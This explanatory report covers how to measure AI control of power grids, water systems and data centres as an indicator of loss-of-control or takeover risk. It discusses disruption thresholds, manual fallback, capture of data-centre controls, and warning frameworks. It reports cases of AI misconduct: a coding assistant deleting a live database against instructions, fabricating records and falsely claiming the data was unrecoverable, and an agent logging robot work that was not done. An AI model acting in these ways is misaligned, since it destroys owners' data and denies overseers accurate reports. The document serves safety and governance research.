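Kraken's software commands 2.5 GW of household devices. That much could cause serious trouble on a small country's grid but very little on China's, because the disruption depends on how large a loss the grid can absorb. AI systems would need much more control to keep a grid running without people than to disrupt it.

No single percentage of automated equipment can mark both thresholds. Even if a country had automated 99 percent of its physical work, AI systems there could still need people for the rest, while a power grid can collapse after suddenly losing less than a tenth of its supply.

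### What a power grid can absorb

The threshold for disrupting an electricity grid is unusually well documented, because grid companies plan for sudden losses. When a large power station fails, the others can't immediately meet demand, and the grid's frequency starts to fall. Frequency is the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, normally 50 in Europe and 60 in North America. If it falls too far, more power stations disconnect to protect themselves, which worsens the shortage. A sudden loss of demand makes the frequency rise.

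Grid companies therefore keep reserves, which are power stations, batteries and large customers that can quickly change how much they produce or use. Regional Group Continental Europe's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* describes several layers. The first reacts automatically to stop the frequency from drifting further, and the second automatically brings it back to normal. Operators then call on slower reserves, some of which must respond within 15 minutes, to free the faster ones for the next failure.

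The first layer is traditionally sized for a "reference incident", which Luxembourg's regulator, ILR (2025), describes as the worst combination of outages that the grid companies expected. The EU rule, in the text published by the Spanish regulator CNMC, sets it at 3 GW for continental Europe, for a loss of either generation or demand.

A reasonable first estimate is that a single system would have to control three gigawatts of equipment to threaten the continental European grid. DNV's simulations of solar inverters suggested the same figure. An AI system with the same remote access as one of the larger inverter manufacturers would already control more than that.

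The estimate is rough. The EU rule also lets grid companies use probabilities to size the first layer, so that it falls short no more than once in 20 years. They adopted this method in December 2025, so the amount they need can change with conditions on the grid. The calculation also concerns accidents, which happen at random times, whereas a deliberate act can be timed.

### Accidents in Virginia and Spain

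On 10 July 2024, data centres in Virginia cut their demand on the grid by about 1,500 megawatts in under a minute and a half, which grid operators hadn't anticipated. According to the *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by NERC, which sets North American grid standards, a power line had failed and the data centres' own protective equipment switched them to backup power.

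The grid's frequency rose only slightly, to 60.047 cycles per second, and was back to normal in about four minutes. But about 1,260 megawatts of the demand stayed off the grid for hours because staff had to reconnect many of the data centres by hand.

A larger accident followed in the same area on 22 July 2026. About 3.8 GW of data-centre demand disconnected, according to PJM, which runs the regional grid. Demand across PJM's area fell from 100 GW to 96.2 GW. Operators reduced power station output and brought the imbalance within limits in nine minutes.

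These data centres disconnected because their equipment responded to the same disturbance in similar ways. They had different owners, and nobody had commanded them to disconnect. An inventory that lists only what each AI system commands would miss this kind of risk. If a hundred AI systems with separate owners all reacted to a price or a fault in the same way, their combined change in power could exceed a grid's reserves.

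The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 followed a smaller initial loss than Virginia's in 2026. Shortly before the collapse, power stations producing 2.2 GW disconnected within 20 seconds, according to the American electricity research institute EPRI (2025). That was about 7 percent of the two countries' demand and well below the 3 GW reference incident. More power stations then disconnected, and all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The loss was 25.6 GW in Spain and 5.9 GW in Portugal, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

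| Accident | Sudden loss | Spread | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, July 2024 | 1.5 GW of demand | Data centres in one area | Frequency normal in about four minutes; most of the demand off the grid for hours |
| Virginia, July 2026 | 3.8 GW of demand | Data centres in one area | Imbalance within limits in nine minutes |
| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | 2.2 GW of generation in 20 seconds, then supply to all 31.5 GW of demand | Both mainlands; France lost only 7 megawatts, according to Power Peak Digest | 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain |

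The expert panel that investigated the blackout found many interacting causes, including gaps in voltage control (ENTSO-E, *28 April 2025 Blackout*). Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through the grid, and reserves can replace missing power without keeping it within limits. A loss smaller than 3 GW can therefore cause a blackout when a grid is already in difficulty, so 3 GW isn't a safe limit for AI control.

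### Why duration matters as much as size

A small, long outage can do more harm than a large, short one. If nobody in Spain or Portugal had got power back until the restoration was complete, the two countries would have gone without about 480 gigawatt-hours of electricity. (One gigawatt-hour is one gigawatt for one hour.) If customers who normally use 3 gigawatts lost their supply for a month, they would go without 2,160 gigawatt-hours, more than four times as much, although the initial loss would be less than a tenth of the size.

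The harm from an outage also tends to grow faster than its length. A hospital with two days of generator fuel can easily get through a six-hour outage but faces an emergency on the third day of a longer one.

Spain and Portugal recovered from the blackout within a day partly because their neighbours still had electricity. ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* credits hydroelectric plants and the connections to France and Morocco. If one AI system had run all four countries' grids and failed in all of them, less help would have been available.

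Individual plants can take much longer to recover than a grid. In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, an American cybersecurity training company, 31 percent of ransomware incidents in industrial control systems put a facility or system out of action for eight to 30 days, and another 11 percent for one to three months (Hinton 2026, *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*). In the previous year's survey, 19 percent of all incidents took more than a month to fix (Christopher 2025, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*).

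Broken equipment can prolong an outage, since a large grid transformer can take more than a year to replace. A few seconds of control over hard-to-replace equipment could therefore matter more than a year of control over equipment that restarts easily.

Control systems can be slow to replace too. When SANS asked how long it would take to switch to a different automation vendor, 42 percent of respondents said one to three years, 28 percent said three to five years, and 6 percent said they would have to rebuild the facility.

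### Whether people could run the plant by hand

If an automatic system fails for a month, manual fallback helps only if people can run the process by hand for a month. SANS asked 696 people who work in industrial security whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports that only 15 percent said they were fully capable, while 34 percent said they were partially capable and 40 percent didn't know.

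The result is uncertain because it relies on people's opinions of their own plants, and seven security vendors sponsored the survey. The scenario is also more severe than the loss of an AI system. If a plant's AI only adjusts set points, staff can switch it off and leave the conventional controllers running. They would need full manual operation only if those controllers had also failed, or if staff no longer trusted the controllers because an AI agent had reprogrammed them.

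Water utilities may be better prepared than most. In a separate SANS survey, 61 percent of water facilities had tested and confirmed that they could operate without their usual control-room computers. That fits with how quickly Braham's crews restarted their treatment plant in July 2026. But the question didn't specify 48 hours, and a few pumps are easier to run by hand than a refinery.

The surveys also don't show whether manual fallback is getting worse. In 2023, SANS found that 56 percent of organisations had practised a written plan for operating manually or at reduced capacity during an incident. That figure isn't comparable with the later 15 percent, because an organisation could have practised such a plan without being able to follow it for more than two days. To establish a trend, SANS would have to ask the same question every year.

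### How the threshold can fall while AI control stays the same

Suppose a town uses 10 million litres of water a day and has pumps that can supply 12 million. An AI system controls pumps that provide 4 million litres of that capacity. If those pumps stop, the others can supply 8 million. Staff can run enough of the stopped pumps by hand to supply another 3 million, which brings the total to 11 million, enough for the whole town.

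Ten years later, the AI system controls the same pumps, but several experienced operators have retired. The remaining staff can supply only 1 million litres a day by running pumps by hand. If the AI system stops its pumps now, the town's supply falls short by 1 million litres a day. A tank holding 2 million litres would cover that shortfall for two days before running dry.

The disruption threshold in this example is the spare capacity plus the capacity that people can restore by hand. It fell from 5 million litres a day (2 million spare and 3 million by hand) to 3 million, while the AI system controlled 4 million throughout. The AI system became able to cause a shortage without gaining control of any more pumps, so an indicator that tracked only AI control would not have shown the change.

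Retirements could have this effect at many plants. SANS found that 68 percent of respondents depended so heavily on one or two veteran employees that losing them would delay the response to an incident or put it at severe risk. Only 5 percent reported no such dependence. A plant could therefore lose its manual fallback when one or two people leave, though this doesn't prove that automation has eroded anyone's skills.

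The town could also raise the threshold by training new operators, building a larger tank or buying spare pumps that the AI system can't control. Each step would make the same amount of AI control less dangerous, and some might cost less than replacing the AI system.

### What AI hardware needs from people

Self-sufficiency is much harder to reach, because AI systems would have to replace everyone who keeps their hardware running. People supply fuel, spare parts and new chips, make repairs, and build the data centers. Without them, some shortages would affect the AI systems within hours and others only after years.

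Fuel would probably run out first. Virginia's data centres kept working when they left the grid in July 2026 because they had their own backup power. NERC explains that the batteries in such systems last only long enough for a generator to start. If diesel generators had supplied the full 3.8 GW, they would have burned about 950,000 litres an hour, assuming a typical quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour. That is roughly 27 large road tankers an hour, and keeping them coming would require refineries, drivers and passable roads.

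Solar panels and batteries could reduce the need for fuel, but they break. So do the pumps and fans that cool the servers, and the servers can't run for long without them. Somebody has to find, reach and replace the faulty part. A large stock of spares would postpone the problem, but only for parts that someone had thought to store.

Chips would last longer. If 10 percent of an AI system's chips failed each year and it couldn't get new ones, it would still have 59 percent of them after five years and 35 percent after ten. That would give the AI system time to build a chip factory or persuade people to keep running theirs.

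A measure of self-sufficiency should state how long AI systems could keep running without people. Systems that could last a month on stored fuel would be harder to shut down than today's, but far from independent. To last indefinitely, they would have to handle every step of the supply chain without human help. RAND listed survival without people as one of four requirements for AI to cause human extinction, but a takeover that kept human workers wouldn't require it.

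### How fast robots could build more robots

Robots might close many of these gaps at once if they could build more robots. *The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, and physical output could grow tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace those workers and run factories that build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with current physical technology, the number of robots and factories could double about once a year. In the third, tiny machines that manufacture with atomic precision might copy themselves in days or weeks.

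A fleet of 100,000 robots that doubled every year would grow to 1.6 million after four years and about 102 million after ten. If it doubled every week, it would reach about 102 million in ten weeks. In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill make the case for weekly doubling and discuss how natural resources would limit growth. They also think the argument for self-reinforcing improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

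These estimates are about what could happen after AI systems can do nearly all the relevant thinking and robots can do the physical work. They aren't forecasts based on today's robot sales. In the first stage, AI systems would still depend on human workers, no matter how much the economy grew.

The main objection is that the number of robots can't keep doubling unless the supply of every part they need doubles too. Suppose robots can make all their own parts except one type of bearing, and human-run factories make enough of those bearings for 50,000 robots a year. The fleet would then grow by only 50,000 a year, however many of the other parts the robots made. Starting from 100,000 robots, it would reach 600,000 after ten years, compared with 102 million if it doubled every year.

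Robots could eventually learn to make the bearings, so the objection is a stronger argument that growth would start slowly than that it would never happen. One reader replied to Davidson and Hadshar that biological machines might avoid complicated supply chains, since fruit flies can double their mass every one to three days. Fruit flies prove that fast copying is physically possible, but no one has built a biological machine that can make a transformer, and the proposal depends on technology far beyond today's factories.

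Another objection is that robots lack the dexterity to replace human hands. This is a real obstacle for today's humanoids, but it may matter less for mass production, because a machine designed to make one part in large numbers doesn't need fingers. *Toward deep automation* argues that humanoid robots aren't what advanced manufacturing needs, and calls it naïve to picture factories full of robots using their hands.

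Repair is harder to automate than routine production because faults occur in awkward places and no two are quite the same. A worker might have to crawl under a pipe, free a rusted bolt and improvise a seal. Robots' limited dexterity could therefore delay AI self-sufficiency even if production were fully automated. A useful measure of progress towards self-sufficiency would include how often people have to enter automated plants and what they do there, as well as how many robots the plants contain.

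### Control of equipment and political power

Spain's government stayed in office throughout the 2025 blackout. An AI system that caused the same blackout would have shown that it could disrupt the country, but it would not have been governing it. People could still have disconnected the system, refused its orders and restored power. For a takeover to succeed, these responses would have to fail, or people would have to stop attempting them.

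In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) make a similar distinction for the data centres that run AI systems. They define capture as a state in which a lawful authority can no longer carry out an essential function, such as stopping a program, and has no independent way to restore it. The authority may still have all its legal powers and even own the computers. The term describes the state of the infrastructure and doesn't imply a political event or any intention by the AI systems.

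The most important requirement is that a backup control be independent of the AI systems. Suppose a regulator orders a data centre to stop a program, but AI agents manage the logins and decide which orders are valid. A second control panel that depends on the same logins would give the regulator no extra protection. A technician who can cut the power by hand might provide some, if the agents can't keep the technician out or restart the program elsewhere.

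Sahoo and Shenk also separate exposure from capture. A data centre with no independent backup is exposed, even if its AI agents obey every order. It becomes captured only if an order fails and nobody can restore control. An exposed data centre could seem well behaved for years, so a clean record doesn't show that people could take it back.

Their analysis is a small model worked through by hand, with no experiment, so it provides useful definitions but no evidence about how often capture might happen. It also doesn't specify who benefits from capture. A company could keep full control of its AI systems while the lawful government lost control of them, which would be a serious political problem but not an AI takeover.

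### When disconnection becomes too costly

People may be able to disconnect an AI system and still decide against it. Suppose that leaving a dangerous system connected would cause €10 billion of damage, and disconnecting it would cost €100 million. On these figures, disconnection is worthwhile if the chance that the system is dangerous is above 1 percent. If disconnection costs €2 billion, the chance has to be above 20 percent. Disconnection costs more as a country depends more on the system, so people need stronger evidence of danger before they disconnect it.

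A takeover would do far more than €10 billion of harm, which should make people willing to disconnect on much weaker evidence. But the decision may belong to a water company, which would have good commercial reasons to wait for proof because it would pay the full cost of an interruption and get only a tiny part of the benefit of preventing a takeover.

Some plants may already be in this position with ordinary software. The IT Nerd (2026) quotes John Strand, who owns a security company, as saying that some old control systems can't be isolated from the rest of the network without serious operational problems. SANS also asked what would happen if an organisation's main automation vendor disappeared overnight. Only 10 percent of respondents said they could operate indefinitely, while 58 percent said they would shut down or become unable to operate within a year.

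An AI vendor could become just as hard to do without. Some of the 58 percent in the survey might manage a temporary disconnection for months. But that time would help only if the owner used it to install a replacement, and most respondents expected changing vendors to take at least a year.

The harm from disconnecting an AI system depends heavily on what the equipment it controls does afterwards. If household batteries return to a simple fixed schedule, disconnecting the AI that manages them may do little more than raise electricity bills. If they all stop at once, the grid could lose more power than its reserves can replace. The owner could reduce that risk by disconnecting the batteries from the AI in small groups, if there was time.

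Disconnecting the AI system's own computers from the grid would not shut them down until their backup fuel ran out or someone inside the data centre switched them off. The 2026 accident in Virginia showed that a large grid can lose 3.8 GW of data-centre demand and recover its balance in minutes, but the data centres kept running on backup power.

Owners could practise disconnection to find out how much it would disrupt their operations, but only 29 percent of the organisations SANS surveyed do the groundwork of testing their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16 percent have never formally tested them. In a smaller survey of security executives, everyone who answered expected production to continue if the office network was fully compromised, and 62 percent expected to rely on manual controls for a time. The executives who would order a disconnection may therefore expect less disruption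 than the operators who would have to carry it out do.

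## Combining the counts into a risk indicator

Researchers have begun to build warning systems for losing control of AI, but these mostly track how AI systems behave rather than how much equipment they control. The risk depends on both, because a deceptive AI system that can only edit documents is less dangerous than one that can also shut down a power station.

### What existing warning systems track

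The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published a warning framework in February 2026. It adapts a method that US intelligence analysts used in the Cold War to anticipate missile launches, troop deployments and buildups of military equipment. Analysts list in advance the signs that would suggest trouble, then look for evidence of each one.

The institute's list has seven signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. Unauthorised acquisition of resources comes closest to covering equipment. It would include an AI agent that broke into a pumping station, but not one that owners had already put in charge of a hundred pumping stations. Cold War analysts watched the other side's equipment as well as its intentions, but the institute's version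 of their method leaves out equipment.

The framework also has warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, the signs appear only in research. At Level 3, they form consistent patterns in real use, and at Level 5, control has broken down and harm is occurring on a large scale. The framework mentions critical infrastructure only at Level 5, as somewhere the effects might spread. The institute takes no position on which level applies today.

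Ritika Verma, who co-wrote the framework, explains in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people could still reverse the situation. That depends partly on whether operators can fall back on manual control, so anyone assigning a warning level would need information that none of the seven signs provides.

In 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database against instructions, created more than 4,000 fake user records, and wrongly told the company that the data couldn't be restored. The institute treats this as evidence of deception, self-preservation and scheming. The incident seems to meet most of the main criteria for Level 4, with at least three signs in one case, concealment and measurable harm, but it doesn't meet the requirement that incidents be widespread. Stix and colleagues put the same incident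 in their lowest category, "deviation", and don't count it as loss of control because the damage was small and easy to contain.

Both judgements are reasonable. The institute was looking at what the assistant did, while Stix and colleagues were looking at how much harm resulted. If the assistant had been dispatching power stations, the same behaviour could have caused a blackout.

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger, which is a good reason to measure control early. Their recommendations include tracking computing resources, but an AI system's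 ability to control power and water infrastructure deserves the same attention.

Stix and colleagues come closer to a measure of equipment, because they look at where an AI system works and what it can do there. For example, an AI system that transcribes an army's old documents poses less risk than one that helps to choose its targets. Stix and colleagues class critical infrastructure as high-stakes because failures there can do severe harm and spread before people can respond. They use a checklist that covers one deployment at a time, so an indicator would have to add up the answers from thousands of deployments.

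Adding up the counts would also make it easier to interpret reports of bad behaviour. The Loss of Control Observatory counted more than 300 reported incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The number may have risen because AI systems became less reliable, because people used them more, or because people reported more of what went wrong. If researchers knew how many systems were in use, they could calculate the number of reported incidents per system.

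*Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. Some governments already have procedures that could use better information. China's emergency law includes a "surveillance and warning" phase, and *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that TC260, a Chinese standards body, has adopted the law's phases for AI emergencies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) matches responses to three classes of severity. A measure of the equipment AI systems can control could help officials choose among such responses before an incident has done its full damage.

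### A census of AI agents' tools

A census of AI agents' tools is the closest thing to an existing count of what the agents can act on. Many agents connect to outside software through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A developer publishes a small program, called an MCP server, that offers an agent one or more tools, such as "read file" or "send email".

For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. Removing duplicates, unrelated code and servers without clearly described tools left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools, which developers had published between November 2024 and February 2026.

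A language model then sorted the tools into those that gather information, those that analyse it and those that act on something. Human checkers agreed with its choice 81 percent of the time. The action tools fall into seven groups, including "physical extensions", which covers robots, laboratory equipment and similar machinery.

Stein measured usage by downloads. Action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads over the 16 months, although a chart in the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* starts at 24 percent. Most of this growth came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a computer, so it isn't evidence that agents gained control of machinery at the same rate. Sixty-seven percent of the tools were for software development and other computing work, and servers devoted mainly to that work received 90 percent of downloads.

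Tools for physical industries were rare. Stein counted 199 for energy, 664 for industrial and agricultural processes, 1,358 for transport and logistics, and 232 for environmental systems, which together make up 1.4 percent of the total. That figure includes tools that only read data and excludes, for example, any robot that the model classified under scientific research, so it isn't the share of tools that move machinery. On Smithery, which records some use, the shares for energy and for industrial processes both rounded to zero.

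Downloads are a weak measure of use. A factory might install a server once and use it every minute for a year, while automated tests might install another every hour and never use it. Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures, and had to treat each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server could both read a tank's level and change a pump's speed, one download would count as a use of both tools, even if the agent only ever read the level. On one of the two download sites Stein used, 13 servers accounted for 79 percent of downloads, so misclassifying a few servers could change the overall trend.

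The largest gap in the counts for physical control is private software. A power company that connects an agent to its control room has good reasons not to publish the tool. Stein describes the results as a lower bound on what agents can do.

Even a complete list of tools would not show what equipment they operate. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), an agent uses the same tool names and commands for a simulated robot and a real one, so the tools alone don't show whether any hardware is involved. In *VIA* (2026), an agent steers a robot's gripper through a visual interface and checks a screenshot after each adjustment. An agent with an ordinary mouse-and-keyboard tool could presumably operate some industrial screens in a similar way, and the census would count that as computer use.

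Records of what agents did can be wrong too. *Robotic Agentic Platform for Intelligent Electric Vehicle Disassembly* (2026) describes an agent that had to remove screws with a robot and update an inventory. In 11 of 30 trials using MCP, the agent recorded all five screws as removed when the robot had removed few or none. These failures disappeared when the agent had a more explicit set of tools. A count of completed actions should therefore rely on sensors or inspections rather than the agent's own records.

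The census is more useful as an early sign of what people are building. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to its chatbot and eight months before OpenAI did. Stein also tracked payment tools for British financial authorities and found that the number of servers able to carry out payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

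The payment study graded servers by how much they could do: show past payments, prepare a request, pay through another company, or pay directly. An energy regulator could grade equipment tools the same way, by whether they can read a meter, propose a setting, send it to a control system that can refuse it, or move a valve directly. The regulator would then see interest in connecting agents to machinery grow before the first large deployments.

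That early warning may not last. AI coding agents helped write 6 percent of new servers in January 2025 and 62 percent in February 2026. Stein expects the method to stop being useful if agents start building their own tools as needed, since those tools might never be made public.

### Choosing what to measure

A count of tools can supplement a count of equipment but can't replace it. For the equipment itself, the main candidates have different weaknesses.

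| Measure | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of devices | Shows how widely AI control has spread | Counts a car charger and a power station equally |
| Share of capacity | Shows how much of a service AI systems could affect | Hides whether one system or a hundred are in control |
| Level of authority | Separates advice from direct control | Written policy may differ from practice |
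| Concentration | Shows dependence on one model, vendor or platform | Can be high when the total is tiny |
| Time to manual fallback | Shows how long people would need to restore the service by hand | Owners may be too optimistic unless they test it |
| Obtainable control | Covers equipment that nobody has given to an AI system | Laboratory results may not apply to working plants |

The number of devices is the easiest figure to collect and probably the least useful. Half a million car chargers can affect a grid about as much as one large power station, but a device count would give them 500,000 times the weight.

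Capacity is a better measure, but only within one sector. It is measured in gigawatts for power stations, litres per day for waterworks, and vehicles for taxi companies. Combining these into a single total would require deciding how many driverless taxis equal a gigawatt, and the total would depend more on that choice than on how much infrastructure AI systems control. Each sector therefore needs its own figures.

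Time to manual fallback should come with a second number: how long people could keep the service going.

For concentration, the calculation is one that economists use for market shares. Divide each AI system's capacity by the total capacity under AI control, square each result, and add them up:

*C = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²*

Here, *s₁* is the first system's share, *s₂* is the second's, and *n* is the number of systems. *C* is 1 if one system controls everything and 0.1 if ten systems have equal shares. Squaring the shares gives more weight to large systems, so adding a few tiny systems to a dominant one barely changes *C*.

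### A worked example

Suppose two regions each have 10 GW of generating capacity. In Region A, eight unrelated AI systems control 0.5 GW each, while in Region B, a single AI system controls 2 GW.

| Measure | Region A | Region B | Region A if all eight systems use one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity under AI control | 4 GW | 2 GW | 4 GW |
| Share of the region's capacity | 40 percent | 20 percent | 40 percent |
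| Largest single share of the region's capacity | 5 percent | 20 percent | 40 percent |
| Concentration | 0.125 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose each grid can absorb a sudden loss of 1.5 GW. In Region B, one faulty or hostile system could cause a larger loss by itself, while in Region A at least four would have to fail or act together. A ranking by total share would still put Region A first, because it has twice as much capacity under AI control.

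The last column shows that the result depends heavily on what counts as "unrelated". Eight companies might each buy their control software from a different vendor, and all eight vendors might build it on the same language model. A faulty update to that model could then affect all 4 GW at once. Regulators would have to calculate concentration separately for operators, vendors and models, because a region can look diverse at one of these levels and have a single point of failure at another.

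Manual fallback could change the ranking again. If Region B's staff could restore the 2 GW by hand within an hour, a failure would reduce electricity supply by at most 2 gigawatt-hours. If Region A's staff needed a week to restore even one of their 0.5 GW systems, that failure could reduce supply by 84 gigawatt-hours, unless other power stations made up the difference.

Combining the total share and the concentration into one score can hide whether any single system could exceed the 1.5 GW limit, which is what a grid operator would most need to know. Suppose the score is calculated by squaring each system's share of the whole region's capacity and adding up the results. Region A scores 0.02 and Region B scores 0.04. A third region with four unrelated systems controlling 1 GW each would also score 0.04, even though none of its systems could exceed the limit alone and Region B's could.

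A small set of measures is more informative than one total. For each sector, these could include the share of capacity at each level of authority, the tested time to manual fallback, and the largest share of capacity that depends on a single model, vendor or platform. Concentration helps explain changes in that largest share. Obtainable control should be reported separately, because a laboratory success rate can't be meaningfully added to a number of gigawatts.

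The set would also help a regulator decide what to do. If Region B gave an unrelated system control of half of its 2 GW, the total would stay at 20 percent, but neither system could exceed the limit alone. Training staff to restore the power faster would improve a different figure in the set. A regulator who had only the total would have no reason to do anything except slow the adoption of AI.

Listing the model behind each system would also let a regulator look up what a model controlled on the day researchers found that it had started deceiving its users. The finding might justify switching to manual control if the model controlled 2 GW, but a response could wait if it only wrote advertisements.

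### Where the indicator could go wrong

No AI takeover has happened, so nobody can check how well any indicator predicts one. Researchers can only test an indicator against smaller failures and examine how easily it could mislead people.

Safe, narrow automation is the most likely source of false alarms, since installing many harmless pump controllers could raise the share of capacity under AI control from 5 to 30 percent. Reporting narrow controllers separately from general agents would prevent many of these false alarms, as long as regulators list a controller under a general agent if that agent can reprogram it.

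Even a good indicator would give mostly false alarms if real danger were rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 regions are in danger, and the indicator flags 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the safe ones. It would flag 9 dangerous regions and 99 safe ones, so only one alarm in 12 would be real. An alarm should therefore usually lead to an inspection or a test of manual operation before anyone considers a costly shutdown.

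Missed warnings are a more serious problem. Repeating a fixed test such as PLCBench after every major model release would catch some jumps in how much control AI systems could obtain. But it would miss an agent that controlled infrastructure through hired people, or through prices and forecasts.

Double counting could inflate the totals. If the owner of a 100-megawatt battery, the company that schedules it and the manufacturer that updates its software each report its full capacity, a simple sum would give 300 megawatts. A register could avoid this by giving each battery one identification number and listing everyone who can command it. The battery would then count once towards the regional total, while still counting towards the capacity that each of the three can command.

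The concentration formula assumes that the shares add up to 100 percent, but if three companies can each command the same battery, they add up to 300 percent. A regulator could assign the battery to whichever company can override the others, or in such cases report the largest reach of any one company instead of concentration.

Publication delays matter because AI changes quickly. If the capacity under AI control doubled every year and the figures took nine months to publish, the true amount would be 68 percent higher by the time they appeared. Agents' abilities may change even faster. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would nearly quadruple in nine months. An annual survey might be adequate for manual fallback, which changes as staff retire, but agent tests should be repeated when new models are released.

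Owners would also have reasons to change labels. Kraken calls its scheduling "optimisation", and Yokogawa calls its narrow learned controllers "agents". If a law put extra duties on "AI control", more companies might call their systems "optimisation" instead. Others would label old thermostats as AI to impress investors. A definition should therefore rest on facts that an inspector can check: whether software learned its behaviour from data, whether its commands reach equipment without approval, and who can change its limits.

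Companies could rearrange their systems as well as rename them. If the duty to report started at 1 GW, a company with a 3 GW fleet could divide it among four subsidiaries with 0.75 GW each. Regulators could limit this by adding together all systems that share a model or an update service. A company could also add an approval button that operators press without looking, and report the system as needing human approval. Regulators could limit that by testing whether operators catch planted errors.

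### Who could collect the figures

Existing laws would provide only some of this information. The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management of road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The developer of such a system must register it with national authorities. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them to as late as December 2027.

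A register of safety components would be a poor substitute for a register of the AI systems that control infrastructure. The Act describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but aren't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water pressure monitors. The register could therefore include an AI system that monitors water pressure but omit the one that runs the pumps. Each entry also covers a product rather than an installation, so one entry could represent a single waterworks or five hundred.

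The Act's incident reports would also leave gaps, because they could miss reversible failures, which are the ones worth collecting for an early warning. The Act defines a serious incident to include a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A blackout that engineers repaired within a day might not qualify on that ground, although it could qualify if it injured people or seriously damaged property.

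Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 is more relevant because it applies to critical infrastructure that an AI system controls wholly or partly. It requires the operator to write a risk management policy. This doesn't produce a public count, but an operator who has written the policy already knows what the AI controls. The state could ask for a one-page summary of how much capacity is involved, what the AI is authorized to do, and how long it takes to fall back to manual control.

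California's Senate Bill 53 puts duties on the developers of advanced models instead. According to Stix and colleagues, it includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that developers should identify, respond to and report. A developer may know that its model misbehaved but not that a customer's customer uses the model to run a pumping station. Even an owner who knows what the station's software does may not know which model it uses. If both named the model in the same way in their reports, a regulator could match the reports, which would make them much more useful.

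Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting of AI risks and incidents, and protect AI developers' employees who disclose problems. Stein finds that public tool data are quick and cheap to gather but imprecise, while surveys of regulated companies take months or years longer but can cover private systems. Usage data from AI companies can be precise, but a government needs access to the data, and the companies may not see the highest-stakes uses.

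These methods suit different parts of the indicator. Grid operators and water regulators could collect the figures on capacity and authority, and an institute such as AISI could run the agent tests. One body would still have to set the definitions and keep them the same from year to year, or the figures would be as hard to compare as those for humanoid robots.

### What to publish

A complete register would help attackers find which sites depend on the same software and which would take longest to recover without it. The time to manual fallback is especially sensitive because attackers could use it to identify where an attack would do the most lasting harm. The register would be just as useful to an AI agent seeking control of equipment as to a human attacker.

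If everything were kept secret, voters and researchers couldn't tell whether dependence on AI was growing, and outsiders couldn't find the regulator's mistakes. Secrecy would also protect less than it seems to, because vendors often name the facilities when they announce their successes. For example, it is already public that learned controllers run part of the Fadhili gas plant.

Publishing totals by sector and region would give the public most of what it needs. The regulator could keep the names of sites and the details of their equipment on a system with no internet connection, and let a few independent auditors check the calculations. The EU has taken a step in this direction with the AI Act, which places high-risk systems in critical infrastructure on national registers and many other high-risk systems in a largely public database.

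Totals can still reveal details about individual facilities. If a region reports 400 megawatts under AI control in March and 650 in June, and only one power station opened in between, anyone can guess that AI controls 250 megawatts at that station. Rounding the figures, combining small regions and withholding totals that cover only a few owners would make such guesses harder.

The largest single share is the hardest figure to release safely. It may be the most important one for the public, but in a region with one big battery company, everyone would know whose it was. A regulator could publish only whether any AI system controls more than the grid could safely lose at once. If one does, the regulator could tell the owner first and set a date for publication, as security researchers often do with software flaws. The owner would then have time to divide the control or improve the manual fallback,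 and a reason to do so before publication.
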